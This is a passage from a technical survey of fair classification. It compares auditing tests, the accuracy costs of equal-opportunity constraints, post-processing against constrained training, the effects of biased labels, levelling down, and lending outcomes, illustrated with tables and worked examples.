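An auditor of a finished classifier has to decide whether its population gap exceeds the tolerance. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the main danger, and screening for possible problems, where a missed violation is worse. Their certification test reports a violation only if a lower confidence bound on the gap is above the tolerance. In large samples, it wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time when the gap is exactly at the tolerance, and almost never when the gap is safely below it. Their most sensitive screening test wrongly flags a classifier at the tolerance about 13% of the time.

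The difference grows when an auditor checks many groups. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in 26 groups, with a numerical measure of disparity and a tolerance of 0.25. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by 0.25, certification found 29% of the violations and screening 59%. A regulator could use screening to decide where to collect more data, but a screening flag alone would be weak grounds for a penalty.

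They also audited COMPAS by comparing how often black and white defendants reoffended after the tool labelled them high-risk, which is a different measure from equal opportunity. At 90% confidence, the rate was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for black defendants. This is enough to show that the gap exceeds a tolerance of one point, but not a tolerance of three. The calculation treats the white defendants' rate as known, although it is also estimated from the data, and allowing for that uncertainty would lower the bound. An earlier audit by Cherian and Candès certified a difference of only 1.87 points.

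Suppose the tolerance for an equal-opportunity gap is 0.10, each group has 400 positives, and the true positive rates are near 0.72. At 95% confidence, an auditor can certify a violation only if the measured gap is above about 0.152, and compliance only if it is below about 0.048. Between these values the auditor can conclude neither, so failing to find a violation does not show that the classifier meets the tolerance.

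## The accuracy cost in experiments, and the comparison with post-processing

In experiments, limiting the error-rate gap between groups has reduced accuracy by between zero and several percentage points, depending on the dataset, the family of models and the strictness of the limit. Researchers disagree about whether to impose the limit during training, because a developer can often do as well by training an ordinary model and then choosing a separate cut-off for each group.

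### Five datasets at a tolerance of zero

Donini and colleagues tested their linear constraint, which equalises the mean scores of the two groups' positives, on five public datasets. The tasks were to predict abnormal heart rhythms (Arrhythmia), violent reoffending (COMPAS), incomes above 50,000 dollars (Adult), bad credit risks (German) and any history of heroin use (Drug). The table shows the equal-opportunity gap and the error rate on test data for linear support vector machines that could use group membership. The last column gives the results of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method, applied to the best unconstrained model.

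| Dataset | No constraint | Linear constraint | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.14, 21% | 0.04, 21% | 0.07, 26% |
| COMPAS | 0.17, 24% | 0.04, 24% | 0.21, 33% |
| Adult | 0.14, 19% | 0.01, 23% | 0.10, 20% |
| German | 0.17, 29% | 0.05, 31% | 0.15, 39% |
| Drug | 0.44, 19% | 0.05, 21% | 0.22, 23% |

On Arrhythmia and COMPAS, the constraint closed most of the gap without measurably raising the error rate. On Drug, it reduced a very large gap to 0.05 and raised the error rate by two percentage points. The error rate rose most on Adult, where the constrained model reached 23%, only about one percentage point lower than giving everyone the same decision. A nonlinear kernel did better, reducing the gap from 0.18 to 0.01 while the error rate rose from 16% to 19%.

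Removing group membership from the features shrank the unconstrained models' gaps, for example from 0.44 to 0.25 on Drug, but made the constrained models worse. On Drug the constrained model still had a gap of 0.10, and on Adult it had an error rate of 25% at a gap of 0.01. This fits the theory, in which the best group-blind classifier cannot beat the best group-aware one at the same tolerance.

Donini and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest gap among those that were reasonably accurate, and some of the improvement comes from this choice. As a check, they chose settings for an ordinary support vector machine in the same way. Its gap fell only slightly on Adult (from 0.14 to 0.13) and Drug (from 0.44 to 0.41), but on German it fell from 0.17 to 0.11, which is half of the total reduction on that dataset.

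All these results are for a tolerance of zero. The tolerance limited the difference in mean scores, not the gap itself. With a tolerance of 0.1, nonlinear models had somewhat larger gaps and slightly lower error rates. Donini and colleagues also tried 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3 on the Drug dataset, where looser tolerances gave lower error and larger gaps. They published these comparisons only as plots.

A further test on Arrhythmia used the lasso, a linear method that leaves out most features. The constraint reduced the gap from 0.11 to 0.03 and raised the error rate from 21% to 23%. With half the training data, the unconstrained gap grew to 0.15, and the constraint reduced it to 0.03, again raising the error rate by two percentage points.

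Donini and colleagues kept only datasets on which an ordinary support vector machine had a gap above 0.1, which excluded several common ones. The experiments therefore measure how much accuracy is lost in closing a large gap, but they do not show how often large gaps occur.

### Tracing the curve with many tolerances

Agarwal and colleagues ran their reduction, which trains a series of classifiers on reweighted examples, at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets:

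- Adult, with 48,842 people;
- COMPAS, with 7,918 defendants;
- a study of 20,649 American law students, with passing the bar exam as the label;
- a Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people, with having a prestigious occupation as the label.

The experiments covered demographic parity and equalized odds but not equal opportunity. Across all four datasets, error rates varied much less than constraint violations did. Almost every method removed much or all of the disparity with little effect on accuracy.

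The Dutch data were the exception, with the largest relative rise in error, which Agarwal and colleagues do not explain. A gap in true positive rates is an unlikely cause, because Lohaus and colleagues found an equal-opportunity gap of at most 0.02 on a Dutch census dataset before they applied any constraint. Demographic parity is a more likely cause, since it forces errors whenever the groups' shares of positives differ. If so, the Dutch result is weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost under equal opportunity.

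Post-processing left no measurable disparity on test data, but the reduction sometimes achieved a lower error rate at a statistically indistinguishable disparity. Two pre-processing methods, which Agarwal and colleagues tried only for demographic parity, did less well. Reweighting the examples once before training often left a substantial disparity. Relabeling people close to the decision boundary frequently produced a classifier that another method beat on accuracy, disparity or both.

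### Small and old datasets

The COMPAS and German credit datasets appear in many papers on fair classification, but both provide weak evidence about how much accuracy a classifier loses under limits on error-rate gaps. Cruz and Hardt left them out of their experiments. The German data cover 1,000 people from 1973 to 1975, and coding problems make it impossible to recover a person's sex. Other researchers have found measurement bias in the COMPAS data, as well as label leakage, meaning that some features reveal the outcome.

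Papers also use the name COMPAS for several different tasks. Donini and colleagues predicted violent reoffending for 6,172 people, with an unconstrained error rate of 24%. Lohaus and colleagues reported 33% to 34% on their version. Accuracy losses are therefore hard to compare across papers.

Small test sets give imprecise estimates even when the data are sound. Suppose a test set has 300 people, including 140 positives in one group and 60 in the other. If the true positive rates are near 0.72, the margin of error for the gap is about ±0.14. For an error rate near 30%, the margin is about ±5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the accuracy losses in the table above. Donini and colleagues averaged over ten random splits for every dataset except Adult, but this removes only part of the noise because every split draws on the same people.

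Newer benchmarks are much larger. The folktables collection, which Ding and co-workers released in 2021, contains prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people per task in the 2018 data. One task, ACSIncome, is a modern replacement for Adult. A fifth of its 1.6 million rows makes a test set of 320,000 people, on which the margin for an error rate near 20% is about 0.14 percentage points.

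Even with this much data, the measured gap depends on which groups the researcher compares. With four racial groups, the most accurate model that Cruz and Hardt found for ACSIncome had a gap of 0.38, measured as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. With only black and white people, the gap was 0.16. On two other tasks, predicting who has moved house and who has a job, the two-group gap was below 0.01 without any constraint, so those two-group tasks can't be used to measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy.

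### What a lender loses

A lender cares more about profit than the share of correct decisions. Hardt and colleagues measured the cost in profit, using their 2003 data on American credit scores. They assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as turning away someone who would repay. Lending is then profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 82%. The table shows the profit under each rule as a share of the most the lender could earn if it could freely choose a cut-off for each racial group.

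| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all groups | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender 19.8% of the maximum profit, nearly three times the 7.2% that equal opportunity cost, because it limits every group to the accuracy possible for the group with the least accurate scores. All the figures are for exactly equal error rates, so a lender that allowed small gaps between groups would lose less.

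Hardt and colleagues used post-processing in this study. They chose cut-offs for an existing score instead of training a model. If this works in general, a developer does not need constrained training.

### The case for a constraint during training

Woodworth and colleagues give an example of how post-processing can fail. Group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and another feature matches it 90% of the time. Correcting the most accurate classifier's decisions makes them no more accurate than a coin flip, whereas constrained training would have found the fair classifier with 10% error.

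Post-processing also requires each person's group at the moment of decision, whereas constrained training can produce a group-blind classifier.

The results of Donini and colleagues also seem to support constrained training, since post-processing did worse than their method on almost every measure, but the post-processing baseline was probably not working as intended. A method that equalises the rates on one sample should leave little more than sampling error on another. On COMPAS, post-processing increased the gap from 0.17 to 0.21. On Adult it left a gap of 0.10, which is hard to put down to chance in a test set of 12,661 people.

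### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors have distorted most comparisons with post-processing. One is comparing methods at different tolerances. Constrained training usually leaves a small gap, while standard post-processing software enforces exact equality. In the invented population of groups A and B, the lowest error rate under equalized odds is 26.8% at a tolerance of zero and 26.0% at 0.02. A constrained method with a gap of 0.02 would look 0.75 percentage points more accurate than exact post-processing, even if each were the best possible at its own tolerance. Cruz and Hardt avoid this by using a linear program to find the best group-specific cut-offs for any chosen tolerance. This usually takes a few seconds once the model has scored the data.

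The other error is to start from different base models. A new method may combine a fairness constraint with a better learning algorithm, more computation or a longer search for good settings, and its advantage may come entirely from these additions. To separate their effect from that of the constraint, Cruz and Hardt introduce unprocessing, which recovers an unconstrained classifier from a constrained model. They take the model's scores and choose the cut-off for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring the gap.

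Suppose constrained training on groups A and B produces a model that subtracts 0.125 from the repayment probability of everyone in group A, adds 0.10 for everyone in group B, and accepts people with a score of at least 0.5. It rejects A's 0.6 cell and accepts B's 0.4 cell, which gives an error rate of 25.0% and a gap of 0.13 in group B's favour. Unprocessing lowers the cut-off for A and raises it for B, which removes 120 errors and recovers the unconstrained classifier, with its 19.0% error rate. Because the constrained model's scores keep all the information in the features, post-processing can turn them into the best classifier for any tolerance.

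A different constrained model might give A's 0.6 and 0.05 cells the same score. No cut-off could then separate those cells, so unprocessing could do no better than 21.0%. Comparing models after unprocessing therefore shows which has the more informative scores.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt applied this idea to five folktables tasks and to a survey of medical spending with 49,075 people. They ran each folktables task once with four racial groups and once with two, which makes 11 scenarios with the survey. In each scenario they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of methods with 50 random choices of settings each. Four of the combinations were ordinary learners (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression). The rest added one of five fairness methods, including the exponentiated-gradient and grid-search reductions of Agarwal and colleagues.

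They then unprocessed every model and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, regardless of its gap. They post-processed this model for tolerances at intervals of 0.01 and compared the results on test data with all 1,000 original models. In every scenario, the post-processed model was at least as accurate as every rival with the same gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. The scores from a single model were enough to produce the whole trade-off curve for each scenario.

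Constrained training sometimes helped, however. On three of the five tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. For commuting time and employment, it was a boosted-tree model whose features had first been filtered to remove their correlation with race. For moving house, it came from the grid-search reduction. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain such gains, since the exponentiated-gradient reduction takes about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. Their advice to start from the best unconstrained model therefore has to include models that were trained with constraints and then unprocessed.

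The study covers only equalized odds on tabular data. It includes five fairness methods because few others had usable public code. On the medical survey, by far the smallest dataset, the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate advantage for some other method. Cruz and Hardt also note that scores may be further from the true probabilities when data are scarce, which is when post-processing is most likely to fall short.

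The 2025 benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues compared other solvers but did not include group-specific cut-offs. Its results therefore don't show whether such cut-offs would have matched the best solver with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### When post-processing is enough

The counterexample and the experiments are compatible, because they start from different kinds of model. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that post-processing works well when the scores are close to the true probabilities. Take the share of people above some cut-off according to the model's scores, and the share above it according to the true probabilities. Let $d$ be the largest difference between these shares over all cut-offs, groups and labels. The best post-processed classifier then has an expected loss of at most

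$$L^* + 2\sqrt{2}\, d,$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss of any classifier that satisfies the criterion exactly. The result holds for both equal opportunity and equalized odds. With $d = 0.01$, post-processing costs at most 2.8 percentage points more error than the best possible method.

In Woodworth and colleagues' example, the classifier's output is 1 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the other. The true probabilities take four values:

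| Group membership points to | Other feature points to | Chance of being positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.994 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.679 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.321 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.006 |

The output puts every negative in the first group above a cut-off of 0.8, but only 10% of them have a true probability that high. So $d$ is 0.9, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the developer had kept the four probabilities, a cut-off of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would have produced the fair classifier with 10% error, which accepts exactly the people whose other feature is positive.

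Boosted trees trained on hundreds of thousands of census records probably estimate probabilities well, which Cruz and Hardt suggest is the likely reason they found no counterexample. A developer who must use a simple linear model can be less sure, because the model's scores can be far from the true probabilities no matter how much data there is. Small groups are a problem for both approaches, because the cut-offs and the training constraint both depend on error rates measured on the same few cases.

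Choosing cut-offs by group requires knowing each person's group, however good the scores are. A lender who does not know an applicant's group has to estimate it or train a group-blind classifier under a constraint. Cruz and Hardt used race to choose each person's cut-off, so their results do not show which of these two options is better.

### Choosing the tolerance after training

Post-processing is easier to adjust than most constrained methods, whichever is more accurate. If a regulator tightens the permitted gap, a developer can adjust group-specific cut-offs in seconds, while most constrained methods need a new training run. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, try to keep this advantage while training the model to suit the cut-offs it will later need.

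Their method starts from a formula for the accuracy that a looser tolerance recovers. Let $p$ be a person's probability of being positive, given the features that the model uses. For group-specific cut-offs,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{Acc}(0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\,|2p-1| \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{decision at } \varepsilon \text{ differs from decision at } 0\}\right].$$

Suppose exact equality requires a cut-off of 0.7 on the predicted probability of a positive outcome in one group. The classifier then rejects people between 0.5 and 0.7, although accepting them would reduce errors. Loosening the tolerance lowers the cut-off and admits the people just below 0.7 first. Accepting someone at 0.69 removes an expected 0.38 errors, compared with 0.02 for someone at 0.51. A small loosening therefore recovers more accuracy when many people are just below 0.7.

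The method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains one part of a network to transform the features and another to predict the label from the result. The first part minimizes a mixture of ordinary prediction loss and the distance between scores and the strictest cut-off, counting only people whose decisions that cut-off reverses. Moving their probabilities towards the cut-off makes the classifier for $\varepsilon = 0$ less accurate, because it then overrules predictions that are more confident. The prediction loss has to limit this effect.

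Sakata and Fukuchi tested GFB on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and on Adult and COMPAS. They measured hypervolume, the area of the accuracy–disparity plot between a fixed poor result and a method's results, so higher is better. FairBayes only adjusts cut-offs, YOTO feeds the desired trade-off into the network as an extra input, and EPO and FairBiNN train a new model for each trade-off.

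| Dataset | FairBayes | GFB | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UTKFace | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

GFB came first on CelebA and Adult, and FairBiNN came first on UTKFace and COMPAS. On a second measure, which penalises methods for settings that give poor results, GFB had the best average on all four datasets.

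The comparison with FairBayes is the most relevant to the dispute over post-processing. On Adult, GFB's advantage was less than 0.02, smaller than the variation between runs, and plain cut-offs beat both methods that retrain for every setting. On CelebA, the advantage was 0.09, several times the variation. These results would fit the view that ordinary training already gives nearly ideal scores on tabular data but not on images. They may also reflect that GFB could change the whole image network on CelebA but only a few layers on top of fixed features on Adult.

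On CelebA, GFB took about 50 minutes to train, and finding the cut-offs for ten trade-offs then took 0.05 seconds. FairBiNN needed 37 minutes for each trade-off, or about six hours for ten. All these experiments used demographic parity. The theory behind GFB also covers equal opportunity, but Sakata and Fukuchi have not yet extended it to equalized odds or to more than two groups.

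## Biased labels, and who bears the cost

The trade-off curve measures accuracy against the recorded labels, which are often wrong. Managers may have marked qualified applicants as unsuitable, and doctors may have missed a disease more often in one group. A classifier can predict such labels well and still have a high error rate on the true ones. A constraint that raises the error rate on the recorded labels can then lower it on the true labels.

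### A model of biased data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when this happens. Their model has an advantaged group A with sound data and a disadvantaged group B, a share $r$ of the population, with distorted data. The best classifier accepts the same share of each group, and each person's true label contradicts it with the same probability $\eta$, so both groups contain the same share of positives. Two processes distort group B's data:

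- Under-representation: a true positive stays in the dataset with probability $\beta_{POS}$ and a true negative with probability $\beta_{NEG}$.
- Labelling bias: labellers record each remaining positive as a negative with probability $\nu$.

Suppose a lender has data on 3,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of each group have strong files and an 80% chance of repaying, and the other half have weak files and a 20% chance. The best classifier accepts everyone with a strong file and has an error rate of 20%. A biased clerk then records half of B's repayers, chosen at random, as defaulters.

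| Group B | True positives | True negatives | Recorded positives | Recorded negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Weak files | 100 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

Most of B's strong files now have a negative label, so a classifier trained without a constraint rejects the whole group. The next table shows the results for a group-aware lender that trains on the recorded labels. The true positive rates are measured against the real labels.

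| Constraint in training | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Error rate, recorded labels | Error rate, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Equal opportunity, tolerance 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal opportunity, tolerance 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| Equalized odds, tolerance 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 31.3% | 27.5% |

Exact equal opportunity recovers the best classifier, and loosening the tolerance raises the true error rate. A developer who tested the models on the recorded labels would see the error rate fall as the tolerance loosened, and would choose the unconstrained model.

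The constraint works because random mislabelling does not change the measured true positive rate. Strong files make up 400 of B's 500 actual positives and 200 of its 250 recorded positives, so accepting only those files gives a rate of 0.80 with either set of labels. To reject all of B, the lender would also have to reject all of A, which would add 900 errors in A.

False positive rates do change. Of B's 750 recorded negatives, 300 have strong files, so the best classifier appears to have a false positive rate of 0.40 in B and 0.20 in A. Exact equalized odds rules out that classifier. Training then makes decisions in group A less accurate until the two rates match, which cancels the whole benefit.

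### When the constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier, given unlimited data, if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\,\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu) - \eta\,\beta_{NEG}\right] > 0$$

and

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\,\beta_{NEG} - \eta\,\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)\right] > 0.$$

Among classifiers that meet the constraint, the one with the lowest recorded error rate rejects everybody if the first condition fails and accepts everybody if the second fails. The term $(1-r)(1-2\eta)$ measures how strongly group A's unbiased data favour the right classifier. If B is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter, both conditions hold for any amount of bias that leaves some of B's positives and some of its negatives.

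In the lender's case the two expressions are 0.40 and 0.65. If the groups were equally large and the files indicated the correct outcome for only 60% of people, the first would be −0.10. Constrained training would then reject everybody, with a true error rate of 50%. Unconstrained training would reject only group B, with a true error rate of 45%, so here the constraint spreads the effect of the clerk's bias to group A.

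Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalized odds works when positives from B are missing but every label is right. Reweighting gives B's recorded positives extra weight until their share matches A's. It works for missing positives or labelling bias alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly positive, labellers miss half of B's positives, and two thirds of B's true negatives are missing from the data. A quarter of B's recorded labels are still positive, the same share as A's, so reweighting changes nothing.

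Demographic parity fails when positives are missing from group B's data, because the best classifier then accepts a smaller share of that data than of group A's. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limits under labelling bias. But changing only the labels does not change the best classifier's acceptance rates, and in the lender's case demographic parity also leads to the best classifier.

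Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive exact conditions for demographic parity and confirm that the two conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that the conditions are sufficient when $\eta$ varies from person to person up to a limit below one half, as long as the groups keep equal shares of positives. For a restricted family of models, they prove a similar result if the family's most accurate classifier is already fair and clearly better than the alternatives.

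All these theorems assume that the best classifier for the true labels satisfies the constraint. When it does, the constraint supplies information that the recorded labels lack. If the groups really differ, the constraint can make the classifier less accurate on the true labels. We can rarely tell from the recorded data which is the case.

Sometimes the data limit how much mislabelling there could have been. In the invented population of 2,000 people, 90% of the labels in B's top cell are positive, so random mislabelling can have affected at most 10% of B's positives. The true chance of repayment in B's middle cell is then at most 0.44, which is still below the cut-off, so this kind of labelling bias cannot explain why an accurate classifier rejects that cell.

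### Errors that make the constraint harmful

The recovery result depends on errors that run in one direction. For random errors that depend only on group and true label, Sharma and Deshpande give a general formula for the true positive rate that a developer would measure from recorded labels $\tilde{Y}$:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_g = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \tilde{Y}=1, g)\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + \Pr(Y=0 \mid \tilde{Y}=1, g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g.$$

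The second term is zero when every recorded positive is genuine, as in the lender's case. If the clerk instead flips 30% of B's positive labels and 30% of its negative labels, 30% of B's recorded positives are false. The best classifier's measured rate in B falls to $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, although the real rate is 0.80 in both groups.

A group-blind lender can close this imaginary gap only by making the true and false positive rates equal, which makes its decisions useless. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) prove this in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* for any such noise in one of two otherwise identical groups. Allowing some gap reduces the loss of accuracy, because the measured gap is 0.3 times the difference between the true and false positive rates. The lowest true error rate is 33% at a tolerance of 0.10, and at 0.18 the lender can use the best classifier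 again.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on the Adult census data by adding 30% symmetric noise to women's labels and training with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction. The constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels were correct, and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women.

A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can calculate the true rates from the measured ones. Wang and colleagues propose a formula for this, but it assumes that the classifier's decision is independent of the true label once the recorded label is known. This is false for any classifier with useful features. For the original clerk, whose only errors were recording repayers as defaulters, their formula puts the best classifier's true positive rate in group B at 0.60. The correct value is 0.80, which Sharma and Deshpande's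 formula gives.

Deliberate tampering can do more damage. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) considers an adversary who can replace a random fraction $\alpha$ of the data with anything. With randomised classifiers, the worst-case loss of accuracy is proportional to $\alpha$ under demographic parity and to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, the loss can be large no matter how small $\alpha$ is.

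When one group is small, corrupted data can reduce accuracy more under equalized odds than under equal opportunity. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the data, and an adversary who controls another 1% adds copies of B's members with the opposite labels. B's features then no longer seem to predict the label, and exact equalized odds requires equally useless decisions for group A. Equal opportunity lets the lender keep an accurate rule for A and accept members of B at random at A's true positive rate. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) calculates how few altered labels or group records can make an unfair classifier appear to satisfy equal opportunity.

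A lender may also have no labels for the people it rejected. The classifier accepted everyone whose outcome is known, so its true positive rate among them is 1 in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the measured equal-opportunity gap is then zero, whatever the real gap. To measure the real gap, the lender needs outcomes for some people the classifier would reject, which it could get by lending to a few of them at random.

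### Tests against better labels

Most experiments on accuracy and fairness use test labels from the same source as the training labels. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes simulations by Wick and colleagues that instead used test labels without the added bias, and fairness and accuracy rose together. Under selection bias, however, every fairness method except a semi-supervised one failed, according to *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the same experiment. Reweighting corrected selection bias but not label bias, although Blum and Stangl proved that it can correct either. Its success evidently depends on how closely the data resemble the model in their proof.

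Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a real dataset of 856 school students that records each student's actual result and a person's guess at that result. They trained models on the guesses with ten fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate, as usual, when measured against other guesses, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results. The theory predicts this reversal, though the dataset is small and the actual results may also contain some bias.

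Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared mislabelling with missing data on five tabular and two medical imaging datasets. In the training data, they either removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group or relabelled some of the group's positives as negatives. They left the test data unchanged. Mislabelling damaged equal opportunity more than removal did, and was especially harmful when other features revealed group membership. A rule that requires only representative training data could therefore miss the larger problem. These models had no fairness constraint, so the results do not show how much of the damage a constraint would repair.

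### Levelling down

Even when the labels are right, a gap can close through levelling down. In the invented population, for example, the first step that loses the least accuracy only takes loans away from group A. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell trace levelling down to fairness measures that only compare groups with each other, and so cannot distinguish a gain for one group from a loss for the other. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" and argue that it contradicts the field's aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. They also find that researchers do not collect the evidence needed to justify levelling down, and propose looking at the harms to each group instead.

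One reply is to set a floor on each group's true positive rate and leave the gap free. For the invented population, the options compare as follows:

| Requirement | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.45 | 19.0% |
| Exact equal opportunity | 0.72 | 0.72 | 23.7% |
| At least 0.72 in each group | 0.96 | 0.72 | 21.7% |
| At least 0.96 in each group | 0.96 | 0.96 | 33.3% |

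With a floor of 0.72, group B gains as much as it would under exact equality, group A loses nothing, and the classifier makes fewer additional errors. Exact equality gives loans to 108 more applicants in group B who would repay, but takes loans away from 120 such applicants in group A. Equalizing at group A's original rate would harm no qualified applicant, but the lender would have to accept about 290 people in group B who have only a 15% chance of repaying.

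A one-sided limit loses this advantage if it only bars B's rate from falling more than a fixed amount below A's, because the lender can still comply by rejecting more of A. A limit relative to the overall rate, such as the 95% rule that Cotter and colleagues tested, has the same weakness, because lowering A's rate also lowers the overall rate. To avoid this, the floor has to be an absolute number, which someone has to choose. An absolute floor also permits the remaining gap of 0.24, which a regulator concerned with equal treatment may not accept.

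Whether levelling down is avoidable depends partly on the data. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) observes that if accuracy cannot improve for the worse-served group, equalizing error requires lowering accuracy for the other group. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a bound of this type for groups' average errors. In the invented population, no rule can have an error rate below 24% in group B, so equal error rates would require a rate of at least 24% in group A, where 14% is achievable.

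The bound does not imply a cost under equal opportunity alone, because accepting everyone gives both groups a true positive rate of 1. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* also cites studies that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting bias in existing data. Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument depends on such improvements being possible.

### What a loan does to later scores

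A higher acceptance rate is not always a gain for the people accepted. Liu and colleagues model what happens to a group's credit scores after one round of lending. Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of the group with score $x$, $\tau(x)$ the probability that the lender accepts someone with that score, and $\Delta(x)$ the expected change in the score of a person who gets a loan. The group's average score changes by

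$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. In the model, a rejection is assumed to leave the score unchanged. As the lender accepts more of the group, starting with the highest scores, the group's average score rises, then levels off and eventually falls. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve.

Suppose that in the invented population repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then helps a borrower, on average, only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Without a constraint, the lender accepts B's 0.9 cell, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. Under exact equal opportunity, the lender also accepts 270 people from the 0.4 cell, and the group's average falls by 3.8 points instead of rising. The criterion therefore harms the group it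 was supposed to help.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity and demographic parity can each cause a group to improve, stagnate or decline, depending on the groups' scores. In some cases demographic parity causes a decline and equal opportunity does not. Under a mild assumption, an unconstrained lender never causes a decline, though the group may improve less than it could have. Their simulations with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

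If biased data lead the lender to underestimate how many people in the group would repay, the extra loans do less harm than estimated and may even help. If the 270 people really had a 70% chance of repaying, their loans would raise the group's average by about 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues find that such measurement error narrows the range of cases in which fairness criteria cause a decline.

They also suggest choosing the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most while keeping profit above a set level. The lender would give the group more loans than a profit-maximizing lender would, but would not lend to people who are likely to default. To choose this policy, the lender needs to estimate $\Delta(x)$ well, which is harder than estimating a true positive rate.

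People may also change their behaviour in response to a classifier. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show that an institution can use this response to make the groups' shares of positives equal, which makes equal error rates compatible with equal precision. To equalize the shares, the institution may have to attach different consequences, such as different fines, to the same decision in different groups.

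### When places are limited

A lender can make more loans to group B without making fewer to group A, but a hospital with only 100 appointments has to take some from group A to give more to group B. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study cases like the hospital's. They define the price of fairness as the largest number of true positives any allocation can reach, divided by the largest number a fair allocation can reach. This ratio has no upper limit for equal opportunity.

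Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, and a hospital has 100 appointments. Its records identify every ill person in the first group but give no information about who is ill in the second. The hospital reaches the most ill people, 100, by giving every appointment to the first group. Equal opportunity requires it to give 9 appointments to the first group and 91 to randomly chosen people in the second. About 9 ill people are then seen in each group, 18 in all, so the unconstrained allocation reaches about 5.5 times as many. If each group had 10,000 people and still only 100 ill, equal opportunity would reach about 2 ill people, and the ratio would be about 50. Allowing a gap of 0.10 between the shares of ill people seen in each group raises the total in the first case only from 18 to 26.

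Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a variant that counts only achievable true positives. For each group, it compares the number of ill people the hospital reaches with the number it could have reached by giving that group every appointment. In the example, these maximums are 100 and 10. Each group gets 50 appointments, and the hospital reaches 55 ill people, so the price is 1.8.

With two groups, the price under this variant is at most 2, because if the hospital sees the likeliest cases first, giving a group half the appointments reaches at least half as many of its ill people as giving it all of them would. Bachmat and Livni Navon also prove a bound for an adapted form of proportional fairness, which maximizes the product of the groups' true positive counts when the groups are the same size. In the example, this form gives the same equal split.

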